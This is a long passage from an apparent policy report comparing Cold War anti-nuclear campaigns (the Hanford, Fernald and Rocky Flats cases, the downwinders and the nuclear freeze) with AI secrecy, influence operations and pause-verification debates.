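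As a compromise, an appeals court proposed that the Navy publish a "hypothetical" study without admitting anything. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* in December 1981. The Court held that the Navy had to write a study only if it proposed to store nuclear weapons at the site. Whether it did was secret, so the justices concluded that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny". All nine agreed on the result, but two stressed that the Navy still had to study the danger in private and release whatever was not classified.

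### Mercury in the creek

Campaigners in Tennessee did better less than three years later because they could prove their case without secret information. In 1983, after a federal employee complained about pollution, DOE admitted that its Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge had released two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977, according to the Radiochemistry Society. Two environmental groups sued, and the state joined them. The groups had standing, the right to bring the case, because some of their members lived near the plant.

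DOE argued that the main federal law on hazardous waste did not apply to Y-12. Congress had said that the law did not apply where it was inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. DOE claimed that it was inconsistent because it allowed states to regulate the plant, took away DOE's power to set its own standards, and would force DOE to disclose nuclear secrets. The Justice Department had suggested a narrower exemption in a legal opinion, saying that DOE might avoid particular requirements if it could show that they conflicted with the Act.

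In *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel* (1984), or *LEAF v. Hodel*, Judge Robert Taylor of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee rejected all three arguments. States already regulated Y-12 under other environmental laws, and the Atomic Energy Act did not give DOE sole power over health and safety. He would not assume without proof that waste reports would reveal bomb secrets, just as he would not assume that they would make a private company reveal its trade secrets. If a real conflict arose, DOE could ask the president for an exemption, which it had apparently not done.

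Taylor let the plant keep operating and told DOE to apply for the permits it lacked. He refused to fine DOE, partly because he considered Y-12 essential to nuclear defence. The ruling covered toxic chemicals but left radioactive waste under DOE's control. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News reported that a 1987 federal rule divided mixed waste the same way, giving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states control of the chemical part.

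States still had trouble punishing violations. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about Fernald that Congress had not clearly allowed states to fine the federal government for past breaches of the waste law. Congress did so that October in the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which also required DOE to plan how it would treat its mixed waste. Nuclear safety remained an exception. The U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions* forbid any spending for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, to license DOE's defence plants.

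### Hanford and the 19,000 pages

Dorn Steele's reporting on Hanford began in 1984, when a worker risked her security clearance to warn of a possible explosion at a plutonium factory there. Dorn Steele then obtained documents about an FBI audit of 40 kilograms of missing plutonium. Local officials accused her newspaper of being unpatriotic, a mild version of the disloyalty charge. A month later, Hanford gave journalists their first tour of the factory.

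In 1985 she wrote about farmers across the Columbia River, including a couple who kept a map of their neighbours' cancers and early heart attacks. The map could not prove that Hanford had caused any of them, but it gave people a reason to demand the records. Her newspaper, joined by citizens' groups, sought them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents. In March 1986, DOE agreed to release about 19,000 pages. A local group, the Hanford Education Action League, also published *Hot Water* (Connor, 1986), its own study of contaminated groundwater.

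By the newspaper's count, Hanford released nearly a million curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1957. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident released 15 to 24 curies. The documents also led to the discovery of the "Green Run" of December 1949, when the Air Force had Hanford release a cloud of radiation so that it could practise detecting Soviet plutonium production.

The lawsuits that followed disclosure had limited success. Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997* describes how the contractors acknowledged the releases but argued that the government was responsible for safety and that nobody could definitively link the iodine to specific cancers. Two test plaintiffs with thyroid cancer won jury verdicts, and the litigation ended in 2015 with modest settlements for some of the others.

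### Fernald and its wells

At Fernald, DOE announced in 1984 that 300 pounds of enriched uranium oxide had escaped from a dust collector. Residents also learned that uranium had been found in three private wells in 1981. In January 1985 they filed a class action over the plant, which National Lead of Ohio ran for the government. Lisa Crawford, who lived across the road and had thought the area a good place to raise her son, became the campaign's spokeswoman.

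*Nuclear civil war in Ohio* recounts that the government suddenly changed its position in the autumn of 1988, in response to the residents' $300 million claim. To defend its contractor, National Lead, it admitted what the residents had wanted it to admit, that officials had known about the releases for decades, and argued that the company was not liable because it had followed orders.

A jury put the damages at $136 million in a nonbinding verdict. DOE offered $78 million in June 1989, and a judge approved the settlement that autumn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). DOE had to pay because its contract indemnified National Lead, but it could not use the usual federal fund because the suit was not against the government. It had to ask Congress for the money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Dept. Drops Appeal of Fernald Lawsuit*.

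The settlement paid for emotional distress, lost property value and long-term medical checks. Residents could get the checks without proving that uranium had made them ill, which would have been hard. Gerhardstein and Brown report that people in the medical programme had higher rates of kidney cancer, prostate cancer and melanoma than the researchers expected, but that no study had shown that the plant caused them. The University of Cincinnati, whose doctors helped run the programme, estimates that more than 60% of participants had minimal exposure. Fernald's workers, who could not join the residents' programme, won a separate $20 million settlement in 1994, according to the Deseret News' *Ex-Uranium Workers Win $20 Million Settlement* (1994).

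### The raid on Rocky Flats

In October 1983 about 17,000 people joined hands around the Rocky Flats plant, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Then* (2014). The plant kept making triggers for almost six more years. Also in 1983, an appeals court allowed nearby landowners to sue over contamination under ordinary state law, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *McKay v. United States* (1983).

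Jim Stone, a former employee, did more immediate damage when he gave the FBI documents in 1986 about the practices of Rockwell, the contractor. In December 1988, agents flew over the plant at night to look for illegal burning of waste. Two investigators then wrote a 116-page affidavit to obtain a search warrant, according to A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado. On 6 June 1989, between 70 and 80 people from the FBI and the EPA raided the plant, the first time two federal agencies had raided another.

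Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. The U.S. Department of Energy's (DOE) *Rocky Flats History* notes that one accusation, midnight burning, turned out to be unfounded. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the grand jurors had wanted to indict five Rockwell managers and three from DOE, but that prosecutors were already negotiating a plea deal without telling the jurors. In its own report, Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) concluded that DOE had kept independent inspectors out and that the EPA and the state health department had been lax. Environmental law had little effect at Rocky Flats until investigators enforced it with a warrant.

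### The downwinders

Between 1951 and 1962 the U.S. government exploded more than 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued over some 500 deaths and injuries that they attributed to fallout. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), a federal district judge in Utah heard 98 witnesses. He decided nine of the 24 test cases for the plaintiffs and 14 for the government, and left one open. He found that officials had monitored fallout poorly and told the public too little about it. They had also decided not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

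All nine plaintiffs who had won at trial lost on appeal. In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held that decisions about monitoring and warnings were a discretionary function, so it did not matter whether officials had been negligent. The judges thought the government probably could have planned better. One of them, Monroe McKay, agreed with the result but complained that the old rule "the king can do no wrong" still prevailed.

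The court noted that Congress could still help, and in 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which included an apology and offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind and $75,000 to those who had worked at the test site. Claimants had to show that they had been in a covered area during a covered period and had a listed disease, but not that radiation had caused it. A separate act in 2000 gave $150,000 to many weapons-plant workers who fell ill. Neither act covered most people who lived near the plants.

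Silversmith reported that Congress let the 1990 programme lapse and that no claims were accepted after 10 June 2024. Kimball (2025) reports in *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims* that Congress revived the programme a year later in President Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the Senate 51 to 50. Eligible downwinders now get $100,000 if they claim by the end of 2027, according to Tuba City Regional Health Care's *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*.

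By then supporters of compensation were citing national security as a reason to pay. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said that the victims had "sacrificed their health for our national security" in his office's *Hawley Secures Historic RECA Expansion in Base Text of ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’* (2025). Native News Online reported that members of the Navajo Nation, where the government had mined uranium for four decades, travelled by bus to lobby for the bill. The programme still leaves out some exposed communities. A further bill, promoted by the Office of Rep. Moylan (2026), would cover them.

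### Did the campaigns close the plants?

These plaintiffs asked for permits, records, medical checks and money, all of which officials could grant while the arms race continued. They didn't have to persuade a judge that the United States needed fewer bombs. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze wanted both superpowers to stop building weapons, which required Soviet agreement. Farmers with contaminated wells were also harder to dismiss as Soviet sympathisers than freeze campaigners were.

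A sceptic could reply that the plants closed because the Cold War ended. The dates support this only for some of what happened.

| Outcome | Date | Role of the Cold War's end |
|---|---|---|
| Waste law applies to Y-12 | 1984 | None, since the arms build-up was under way |
| Hanford records come out | 1986 | None |
| Fernald residents settle | June 1989 | Probably small |
| Rocky Flats stops plutonium work | 1989 | Small, since safety violations were the stated reason |
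| Rocky Flats loses its last main task | January 1992 | Large |
| States gain the power to fine DOE | October 1992 | Unclear, though it may have made the law easier to pass |

Other causes also contributed. Most of the plants were more than 30 years old. Hanford's last plutonium reactor shut soon after the 1986 disaster at Chernobyl, whose reactor had a similar design. In 1988, the energy secretary told Congress that the country was "awash in plutonium", and DOE planners were already suggesting phasing out plutonium work at Rocky Flats over the next 20 years.

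DOE planned to reopen Rocky Flats after the raid, and in 1991 a judge refused the Sierra Club's request to block the restart of plutonium work. President George H. W. Bush then cancelled the W88 warhead, which left the plant with almost nothing to make. Had the arms race continued, the government would probably have reopened the plant or built another. The campaigns deserve credit for the disclosures, for extending environmental law to the weapons plants, and for the timing of some shutdowns, but much less for making the shutdowns last.

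The damage was hard to repair even with the plants idle. DOE received more than $23 billion for cleanup between 1989 and 1993 but did not finish cleaning up any major facility, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1995).

### How much AI secrecy is official

AI laws also have national-security exemptions. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a general-purpose model that a company sells to the public remains under the Act even if an army uses it too. In the United States, White House rules on how federal agencies use AI exclude national-security systems. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety documents but lets them redact passages to protect national security, public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets.

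Some testing of AI models is classified. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that now runs the weapons complex, has examined Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Keeping the details secret makes sense, because a list of the right answers would help somebody build a bomb, but outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust. A government can be much more open about other kinds of test, as CAISI was when it published its scores for DeepSeek's model.

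Most AI secrecy, however, is commercial. Companies hide their training data, methods and unreleased models mainly to stop competitors from copying them. An AI employee who speaks out is more likely to be fired or sued than to be prosecuted, as someone who revealed nuclear secrets could be. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' shares if they criticised the company.

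Commercial secrecy can be harder for campaigners to break than government secrecy. The Freedom of Information Act opened Hanford's files because they belonged to the government. The Act does not cover a private company's own files, and it exempts trade secrets that companies give to officials. AI campaigners therefore need new disclosure laws or a lawsuit that forces a company to hand over documents.

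AI developers also lack the weapons contractors' other legal protections. They largely regulate themselves because legislatures have passed few rules, but no law reserves that role for them. No general federal indemnity covers their damages, so they risk their own money when sued. Developers that build AI under defence contracts could face less liability, because the Supreme Court has given contractors some immunity since 1988 when they follow the government's specifications.

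Finding victims is a greater difficulty for AI safety advocates. A parent who blames a chatbot for harm to a child has a claim much like those of the Fernald residents. But someone who fears that a future model will escape human control has no existing harm, such as a contaminated well, to show a judge, and may have to rely on whistleblowers and test results.

If a company or agency objects that a safety rule would expose secrets, legislators can ask which ones, as Judge Taylor did. SB 53 already does a little of this. A developer that blacks out part of a safety document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

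## The nuclear freeze: asking both sides to stop, and the charge of helping the enemy

Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, unlike the neighbours of Hanford and Fernald, wanted to stop the arms race itself, so they faced the objection that stopping unilaterally would handicap their own country. They answered it by asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop at the same time.

### A demand addressed to both governments

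Randall Forsberg, an American defence analyst, once worked as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that test-ban talks in the early 1960s had broken down over the number of yearly inspections. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets would accept three, and she wondered why they had not settled on five.

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg spoke to Mobilization for Survival, a coalition whose main member groups were already campaigning for the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Wittner quotes her recollection of telling them that if they made the demand bilateral, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". She had earlier wanted to add a demand for non-intervention abroad but dropped it.

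Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union adopt a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. The goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral", she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. Neither country would have to stop unless the other did.

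Forsberg also designed the freeze to be easy to check. In the *Scientific American* article *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg argued that it had to cover testing, production and deployment together so that satellites and on-site inspectors could verify it. A ban on new missiles is easier to verify than a limit of 100 per side, because inspectors need to find only one missile to prove a violation, rather than count them all. Some factories would still have to operate under special safeguards to deal with ageing weapons.

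Experts disagreed about how well a freeze could be verified. The Texas Observer (1982) reported that satellites, radar and seismic sensors could verify much of it, but that Steven Baker, an arms-control specialist at the University of Texas, had doubts about monitoring warhead production. Satellites can detect a missile test but not workers assembling a warhead indoors.

### From town meetings to Congress

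Forsberg and a fellow activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over peace groups, then large interest groups and the wider public, and only then enter electoral politics. Few people noticed the *Call* until November 1980, when three state senate districts in western Massachusetts voted on the idea. It won 59% of the vote in districts that also chose Ronald Reagan for president, according to *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022), a review of the historian Henry Maar's book on the movement.

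About 800 town meetings, the assemblies in which New England residents vote on local business, went on to endorse the freeze. So did state legislatures, 17 of them according to Cortright's review and 11 according to his later essay, *Peace Movements and Policy* (2024). By May 1982 the Library of Congress had a briefing paper for members of Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman's *Nuclear Freeze* (1982). On 12 June a crowd marched to New York's Central Park during a United Nations session on disarmament. Cortright puts the crowd at a million people, while an FBI official estimated 500,000.

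Later that year the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and the District of Columbia, and only Arizona rejected it. More than 11 million people voted in favour. Polls regularly found support of 70% or more. But the votes did not commit anyone to a freeze. California's measure, for example, required the governor to write to the president and other federal officials.

Members of Congress took up the idea sooner than the organisers had planned. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution in March 1982 that asked the two countries to "decide when and how" to freeze, whereas Forsberg had wanted them to stop at once. On 5 August the House voted 204–202 to replace a similar resolution with one the Reagan administration preferred.

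The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. By then amendments had lengthened the text from 16 lines to 152, and Representative Leon Panetta told his colleagues that both hawks and doves could read whatever they wanted into it. The resolution was nonbinding, and the Senate rejected it.

Meanwhile, Congress kept funding weapons. Military spending rose, and NATO began placing new American missiles in Europe in 1983. Congress cut the planned force of MX missiles from 200 to 50, but it funded those 50. Representatives could please constituents by voting for the freeze and still vote for new missiles. The freeze campaign failed to produce a binding rule, even though it had more public support than most campaigns ever get.

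### Why a mutual freeze did not end the argument

Opponents of the freeze argued about which country was ahead, whether anyone could detect cheating, and what would make Moscow agree to reductions. They could not simply object that the Soviets would keep building weapons, because the proposal would have bound both countries.

The conservative Heritage Foundation's paper *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) made all three arguments. It said the Soviet Union was ahead in both long-range and regional nuclear forces, and that a freeze would lock in that lead. It called verification "highly difficult, if not impossible". It also argued that Soviet leaders were unlikely to trade superior weapons for inferior American ones. On this view, new American missiles were bargaining chips, and a country that froze first would have nothing to bargain with. Reagan likewise said that putting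 a freeze first would weaken the American case for reductions at the Geneva talks.

The claim about superiority was the weakest of these. Heritage counted three new or significantly upgraded American strategic missiles since 1971 and at least 19 Soviet ones, but that count doesn't measure how much each side could destroy. The Soviets had more land-based missiles, and the Americans had more warheads on submarines. Forsberg thought the two arsenals were roughly equal. With tens of thousands of weapons between them, it is hard to see how either government could have used a modest lead.

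The bargaining argument against the freeze was better. By 1982 the Soviet Union had already deployed many SS-20 missiles aimed at Europe, and NATO had not yet deployed its planned reply. A freeze that year would have left the SS-20s in place. In 1987, after NATO had deployed, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and scrapped the missiles on both sides. Some members of Congress, including Al Gore and William Cohen, accepted a version of this reasoning and offered to support the MX missile if the White House negotiated more seriously.

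### How much the campaign changed

Historians and activists agree that Reagan's policy changed, but they disagree about why. He had opposed the nuclear arms control treaties that earlier presidents negotiated, and members of his administration had talked about prevailing in a nuclear war. In January 1984 he told Congress that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and he later signed the INF Treaty.

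Cortright gives the freeze movement much of the credit, partly because Reagan's tone softened before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. He has a stake in the answer, since he campaigned against the arms race and was arrested at the Nevada test site. But he can point to White House memos, used in Maar's book, in which Reagan's aides worried about the spread of anti-nuclear feeling. The book also describes a group the aides set up to fight the freeze, especially in states with a ballot measure. A newspaper story in a collection assembled by the Library of Congress's Congressional Reference Division presented Reagan's March 1982 pledge of deep cuts as an attempt to stem the freeze drive.

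Wittner goes further and says that the campaign had achieved its goals by the early 1990s. In *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (2009), he describes an administration that came in "roaring like a lion" and left "bleating like a lamb". The superpowers did eventually cut their arsenals, and Congress forced a halt to American testing in 1992. But Wittner's account is too generous, because the superpowers never adopted the freeze, and both built many more weapons in the years when Forsberg wanted them to stop.

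In *How to Save the World*, the sociologist David Meyer suggests judging such claims by looking for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests, since officials seldom admit that protesters influenced them. He tracks spending, weapons development, military doctrine, arms control and presidential rhetoric. By this test the freeze had a mixed record. Rhetoric softened and negotiations resumed, but spending and deployments continued. Meyer thinks the softer rhetoric helped shrink the movement, because people stop marching once the government seems to be dealing with the problem. Maar dates the movement's worst damage to November 1984, when Reagan heavily defeated Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze. Cortright replies that the wider movement kept growing and later won its victory on testing.

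People who credit Reagan's build-up argue that the Soviets came to terms because they could not afford to keep up and had failed to frighten NATO out of deploying its missiles. They can add that Reagan proposed scrapping all intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, before the American movement peaked, though after very large marches in Europe. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race. Cortright concedes that the talks stayed largely deadlocked until Gorbachev arrived, which suggests that neither protest nor the build-up is a sufficient explanation. Meyer combines two of these accounts, arguing that protest helped to bring about the return to arms control, which gave Gorbachev the leverage to pursue his reforms.

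*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), a post on an effective altruism forum, estimates that the protests raised the probability of Reagan's shift by 20–40 percentage points and the probability of the treaties that followed by 5–15 points. If Reagan had a 40% chance of softening anyway, the protests would have raised it to 60–80%, which is different from saying that protesters deserve 20–40% of the credit.

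Harrison based each estimate on a few hours of reading and said he might have missed important facts. He had also taken part in protests about AI. He loosely describes the event as a move by Reagan towards a "nuclear freeze", but Reagan opposed a freeze throughout and moved towards negotiated reductions. Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, so his list cannot show how often protest fails. The figures are reasonable as rough guesses, and he is surely right to put the influence on Reagan well above the influence on the treaties, which needed a willing government in Moscow.

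The best single piece of evidence that the freeze movement influenced Reagan is a remark he made to his secretary of state in 1983, which Harrison quotes. Reagan said that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests public pressure was on his mind more than a year before Gorbachev took office.

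### Soviet agents and the freeze

The charge of disloyalty is hardest to answer when the accuser says critics may be helping the rival without knowing it, because the critics' sincerity doesn't refute it.

Reagan made this charge at a press conference on 11 November 1982, nine days after voters in several states had approved the freeze. The Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982), a folder of White House papers, contains his remarks. He called the overwhelming majority of supporters sincere, but said that foreign agents had been sent to "help instigate and help create" the movement and keep it going. Barron similarly argued in *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, an article in *Reader's Digest*, that most supporters were patriotic but that communists had penetrated and manipulated their movement.

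The House Intelligence Committee had questioned the FBI and CIA about this in July, and it published most of the testimony late that year. Edward O'Malley, who ran the FBI's intelligence division, testified that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had told its contacts to pay serious attention to the American peace movement and had asked some to help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. The US Peace Council, an affiliate of a Soviet front organisation with American communists in key posts, had helped plan the June march. But O'Malley said he would not attribute the large turnout to these groups. According to Time's *The KGB*, he did not think the KGB had manipulated the American movement "significantly".

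The committee's chairman, Edward Boland, concluded that the hearings provided no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the movement. The *Wall Street Journal* disagreed in an editorial now in the Reagan Library's folder for 1983. It accepted that the movement would have existed without communists but thought they had shifted its attention from Soviet weapons to American ones. The *Journal* had looked for banners against the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan at the march and noticed none. Communists could more plausibly have affected the slogans than the size of the crowd, but the absence of such banners is thin evidence that they did, and the movement's main demand still applied equally to Moscow.

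In January 1983 a member of the National Security Council staff wrote that the testimony supported the president's "careful and limited statement that there is influence". It did, but Reagan had made the much larger claim that foreign agents helped to create the movement. That March the FBI released a 29-page report finding that the Soviet Union did not "directly control or manipulate" the freeze movement, according to The Michigan Daily's *Freeze movement not led by USSR* (1983).

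The House still passed its resolution two months later despite the charge, though by then the text was so vague that members risked little. Cortright thinks the bilateral demand helped to deflect accusations of disloyalty. The campaign's allies probably helped too, because Catholic bishops, nurses and the US Conference of Mayors were hard to portray as Soviet agents.

### Chinese accounts and American data centres

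In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on the existential threat from AI. It included two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, reports that allies of the technology industry attacked him for it. At about the same time, some of them began to blame Chinese propaganda for local opposition to data centres. The head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project wrote that Beijing was trying to "talk us into handcuffing ourselves". Experts told Capelouto that this was far-fetched. Samm Sacks of New America thought that Chinese state media were taking advantage of American discontent that they had not created.

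OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on 10 June, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned and that probably originated in China. People using the first group posed as Americans and wrote comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese company whose clients include provincial governments. The second group produced cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy, with instructions to show President Trump but never Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts he ran a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood the internet with coordinated posts.

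Few people seem to have noticed either campaign. OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. It gave the second campaign the lowest rating on a scale of reach, which is for activity confined to one platform. Most of the posts drew little or no visible response.

OpenAI is an interested party because it needs data centres and because accounts linked to the second campaign had spread false stories that hackers had stolen its users' data. Its finding of little reach is more believable for that reason, since a bigger threat would have suited it better. But the company could study only the accounts that used its product and the posts it could trace. Chinese operators who used Chinese models would not show up, so we cannot use the study to estimate the total amount of covert activity.

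The accusations continued after the finding. In *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rosen (2026) accused Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had introduced a bill for a moratorium on data centres, of giving China "unwitting assistance". He also acknowledged that the Chinese campaign seemed to have had little effect. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank, reported that Senator Tom Cotton had asked the Justice Department to investigate known China-linked propagandists.

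| Question | Nuclear freeze, 1982–83 | Data-centre opposition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did people linked to the rival try to influence it? | Yes, including KGB officers | Very probably |
| Did they help to organise it? | Yes, a front group helped to plan the June march | No evidence |
| Did they control it? | The FBI found no direct control | No evidence |
| Did they make it bigger? | An FBI official did not credit them with the turnout | Almost certainly not, judging by the known posts |

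The evidence of foreign involvement was much stronger in the 1980s, when Soviet officers and their contacts dealt with activists in person. Even then, investigators who confirmed the involvement did not find that it explained the movement's size.

A rival's support for a demand doesn't make it wrong. The Chinese operators based some of their comics on a regional newspaper's reporting about the price of electricity supply, and whether data centres raise household bills doesn't depend on who drew the comics. A rival's efforts may suggest what it wants, and Reagan argued that Moscow liked the freeze because the Soviet Union was ahead. But a country can also want something that benefits both sides, as a sound arms agreement would.

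Sanders's panel differed from the fake accounts because he invited named scholars to speak in public. Anyone who wants China to accept the same limits as the United States has to find out what Chinese experts would agree to, and accusations of disloyalty make that riskier. Freeze campaigners faced the same problem, but in November 1985 they still handed Gorbachev a petition with more than a million signatures calling for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop nuclear testing.

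### What carries over to AI

A mutual demand would help AI campaigners as it helped Forsberg. It removes the complaint that only Americans would have to stop and lets supporters criticise both governments. European marchers carried placards against both NATO's missiles and the Soviet SS-20s, which made it harder to call them Moscow's helpers.

Opponents would then argue about who is ahead, as they did in 1982, but the positions would be reversed. A mutual halt in AI would lock in an American lead, so Chinese officials would have more reason to object than American ones. The experts in *Global Times* who saw both sides of the American debate as ways to hold China back had already come close to making this objection. American hawks would probably use the bargaining argument, that a bigger lead now would win better terms later. Treasury Secretary Bessent said something like this when he credited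 the American lead for China's willingness to discuss a safety protocol.

An AI pause would be harder to verify than a nuclear freeze. Satellites could count missile silos, and a halt to production was fairly unambiguous. Large data centres are also visible from above, but the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and satellite images don't show which they are doing. Better algorithms can also make a model more capable without any new construction. They pose the same problem as the warhead factories that worried Baker, but may matter more.

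The freeze also drew on fear of a weapon that everybody understood. Photographs of Hiroshima had circulated for decades. In September 1981, 70% of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was a real possibility, and in 1983 about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. AI has caused no comparable disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed specialists, but it produced no images of destruction. Harrison does offer campaigners one encouraging example from Europe, where people turned against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s even though the crops had caused no disaster.

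Giving up new warheads did not deprive ordinary Americans of anything they used, whereas a halt to AI development would delay products that many of them want. The government bought every nuclear weapon, so Congress could stop one by refusing to fund it. AI companies build frontier models mostly with private money, so Congress would have to pass a prohibition to stop them, which is harder than withholding funding.

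## Jobs, contracts and districts: how weapons programmes are defended and sometimes stopped

Congress rarely refuses to pay for a weapon, even when the Pentagon no longer wants it. The usual explanation is that members of Congress are protecting jobs at home. If so, an industry with factories in enough districts hardly needs to cite a foreign rival to keep its funding.

### Contractors, generals and committees

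Political scientists use the term "iron triangle" for the alliance between an armed service, a contractor and the congressional committees that oversee the military. The service wants a new weapon, the contractor wants the order, and committee members want the work for their constituents. The service asks for the money and the committees provide it. The contractor then hires voters, gives to campaigns and offers jobs to retired officers. In her dissertation, *The Welfare-Warfare State*, Rebecca Thorpe argues that these overlapping interests encourage policymakers to keep buying weapons whatever their national-security goals.

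Contractors widen their support by spreading subcontracts across many states. Rockwell had suppliers for its B-1 bomber in 48 states, and Lockheed Martin, Boeing and their subcontractors made the F-22 fighter in 44, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The economist Robert Higgs explains in *Hard Coals Make Bad Law* that members of Congress care so much about such work because one vote rarely decides an issue and voters give their representative little credit for benefits that go to other people. The title refers to Congress making the armed forces heat bases in Germany with American anthracite, which helped Pennsylvania's mines.

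### Do local contracts change votes?

Studies of roll-call votes mostly find that local military spending affects votes less than the popular account suggests. Researchers typically compare members' votes on defence with the military money in their districts or states, while allowing for ideology. Most of these studies find that ideology matters most and local contracts matter little, according to Benjamin Fordham's *Economic Interests and Congressional Voting on Security Issues* (2008). Fordham challenged that conclusion using key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000. He thought earlier researchers defined economic interest too narrowly, by counting contracts but ignoring what constituents stood to gain from the wider aims of foreign policy.

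Thorpe offers another reason why the average effect looks small. She mapped the plants of the major military companies and found that districts with less varied economies depend most on defence money (*Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book*, University of Washington, 2014). A plant with 2,000 workers matters far more in a small town than in Los Angeles. Every state has military suppliers, but contracts go disproportionately to the South, the West and sparsely populated areas (Thorpe, *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, 2016). An average across all districts would hide a strong effect in these places.

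Voters' opinions about defence can also influence how their representatives vote, even without a local contract. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, compared representatives' votes on the defence budget in 1981 with their constituents' views on military spending during the 1980 campaign. He estimated that public demand added almost $17 billion, about 10%, to the next year's Pentagon budget. Campaigners who attribute all support for a weapons programme to subcontractors may therefore overlook voters who are afraid of a rival.

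Roll-call studies can also understate contractors' influence, because contractors may get what they want in committee, before most members vote. The studies can overstate it too, since a company may build its plants where politicians already favour military spending.

### Four Cold War programmes

In 1967 the Johnson administration justified an antiballistic missile system mainly by the threat from China, which it expected to have missiles able to reach America in the early 1970s. China did not test one at full range until 1980. Physicists including Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin argued that cheap decoys could fool the defences, and residents of suburbs near Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to nuclear-armed interceptors in their neighbourhoods. President Nixon then presented the system as protection against a Soviet first strike and moved it to remote missile fields, which removed most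 of the local opposition. In August 1969 an amendment to stop the system, by the Republican senator Margaret Chase Smith, failed on a 50–50 tie. A 1972 treaty with Moscow limited such defences, and Congress voted to close the only American site in 1975, just as it became fully operational.

The supersonic airliner was a civilian project, but the government was paying most of its development costs. Its supporters warned that the Soviet Tu-144 and the British and French Concorde would end American leadership in aviation. This was mostly the competitiveness argument, with some appeal to Cold War prestige. Environmental groups objected to the sonic boom, economists objected to the subsidy, and Garwin, who had led a review for the White House, testified against the plane. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, by 217–204 in the House and 51–46 in the Senate, although Nixon wanted to continue.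 The rivals gained little by continuing their own programmes. Only the British and French national airlines bought Concorde, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months.

The MX missile was meant to survive a Soviet first strike. President Carter planned to move 200 of them among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that Soviet planners would not know which shelters to hit. Ranchers, environmentalists and Western Shoshone people opposed the plan because of the land and water it would take. In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon church also opposed it. The church leaders could not easily be called soft on communism, and both states had voted heavily for Reagan. He dropped the shelters that October. The church's statement probably helped, but Reagan's defence secretary already disliked the scheme. The government later put 50 missiles in existing silos in Wyoming, although the shelters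 had been proposed because such silos were vulnerable.

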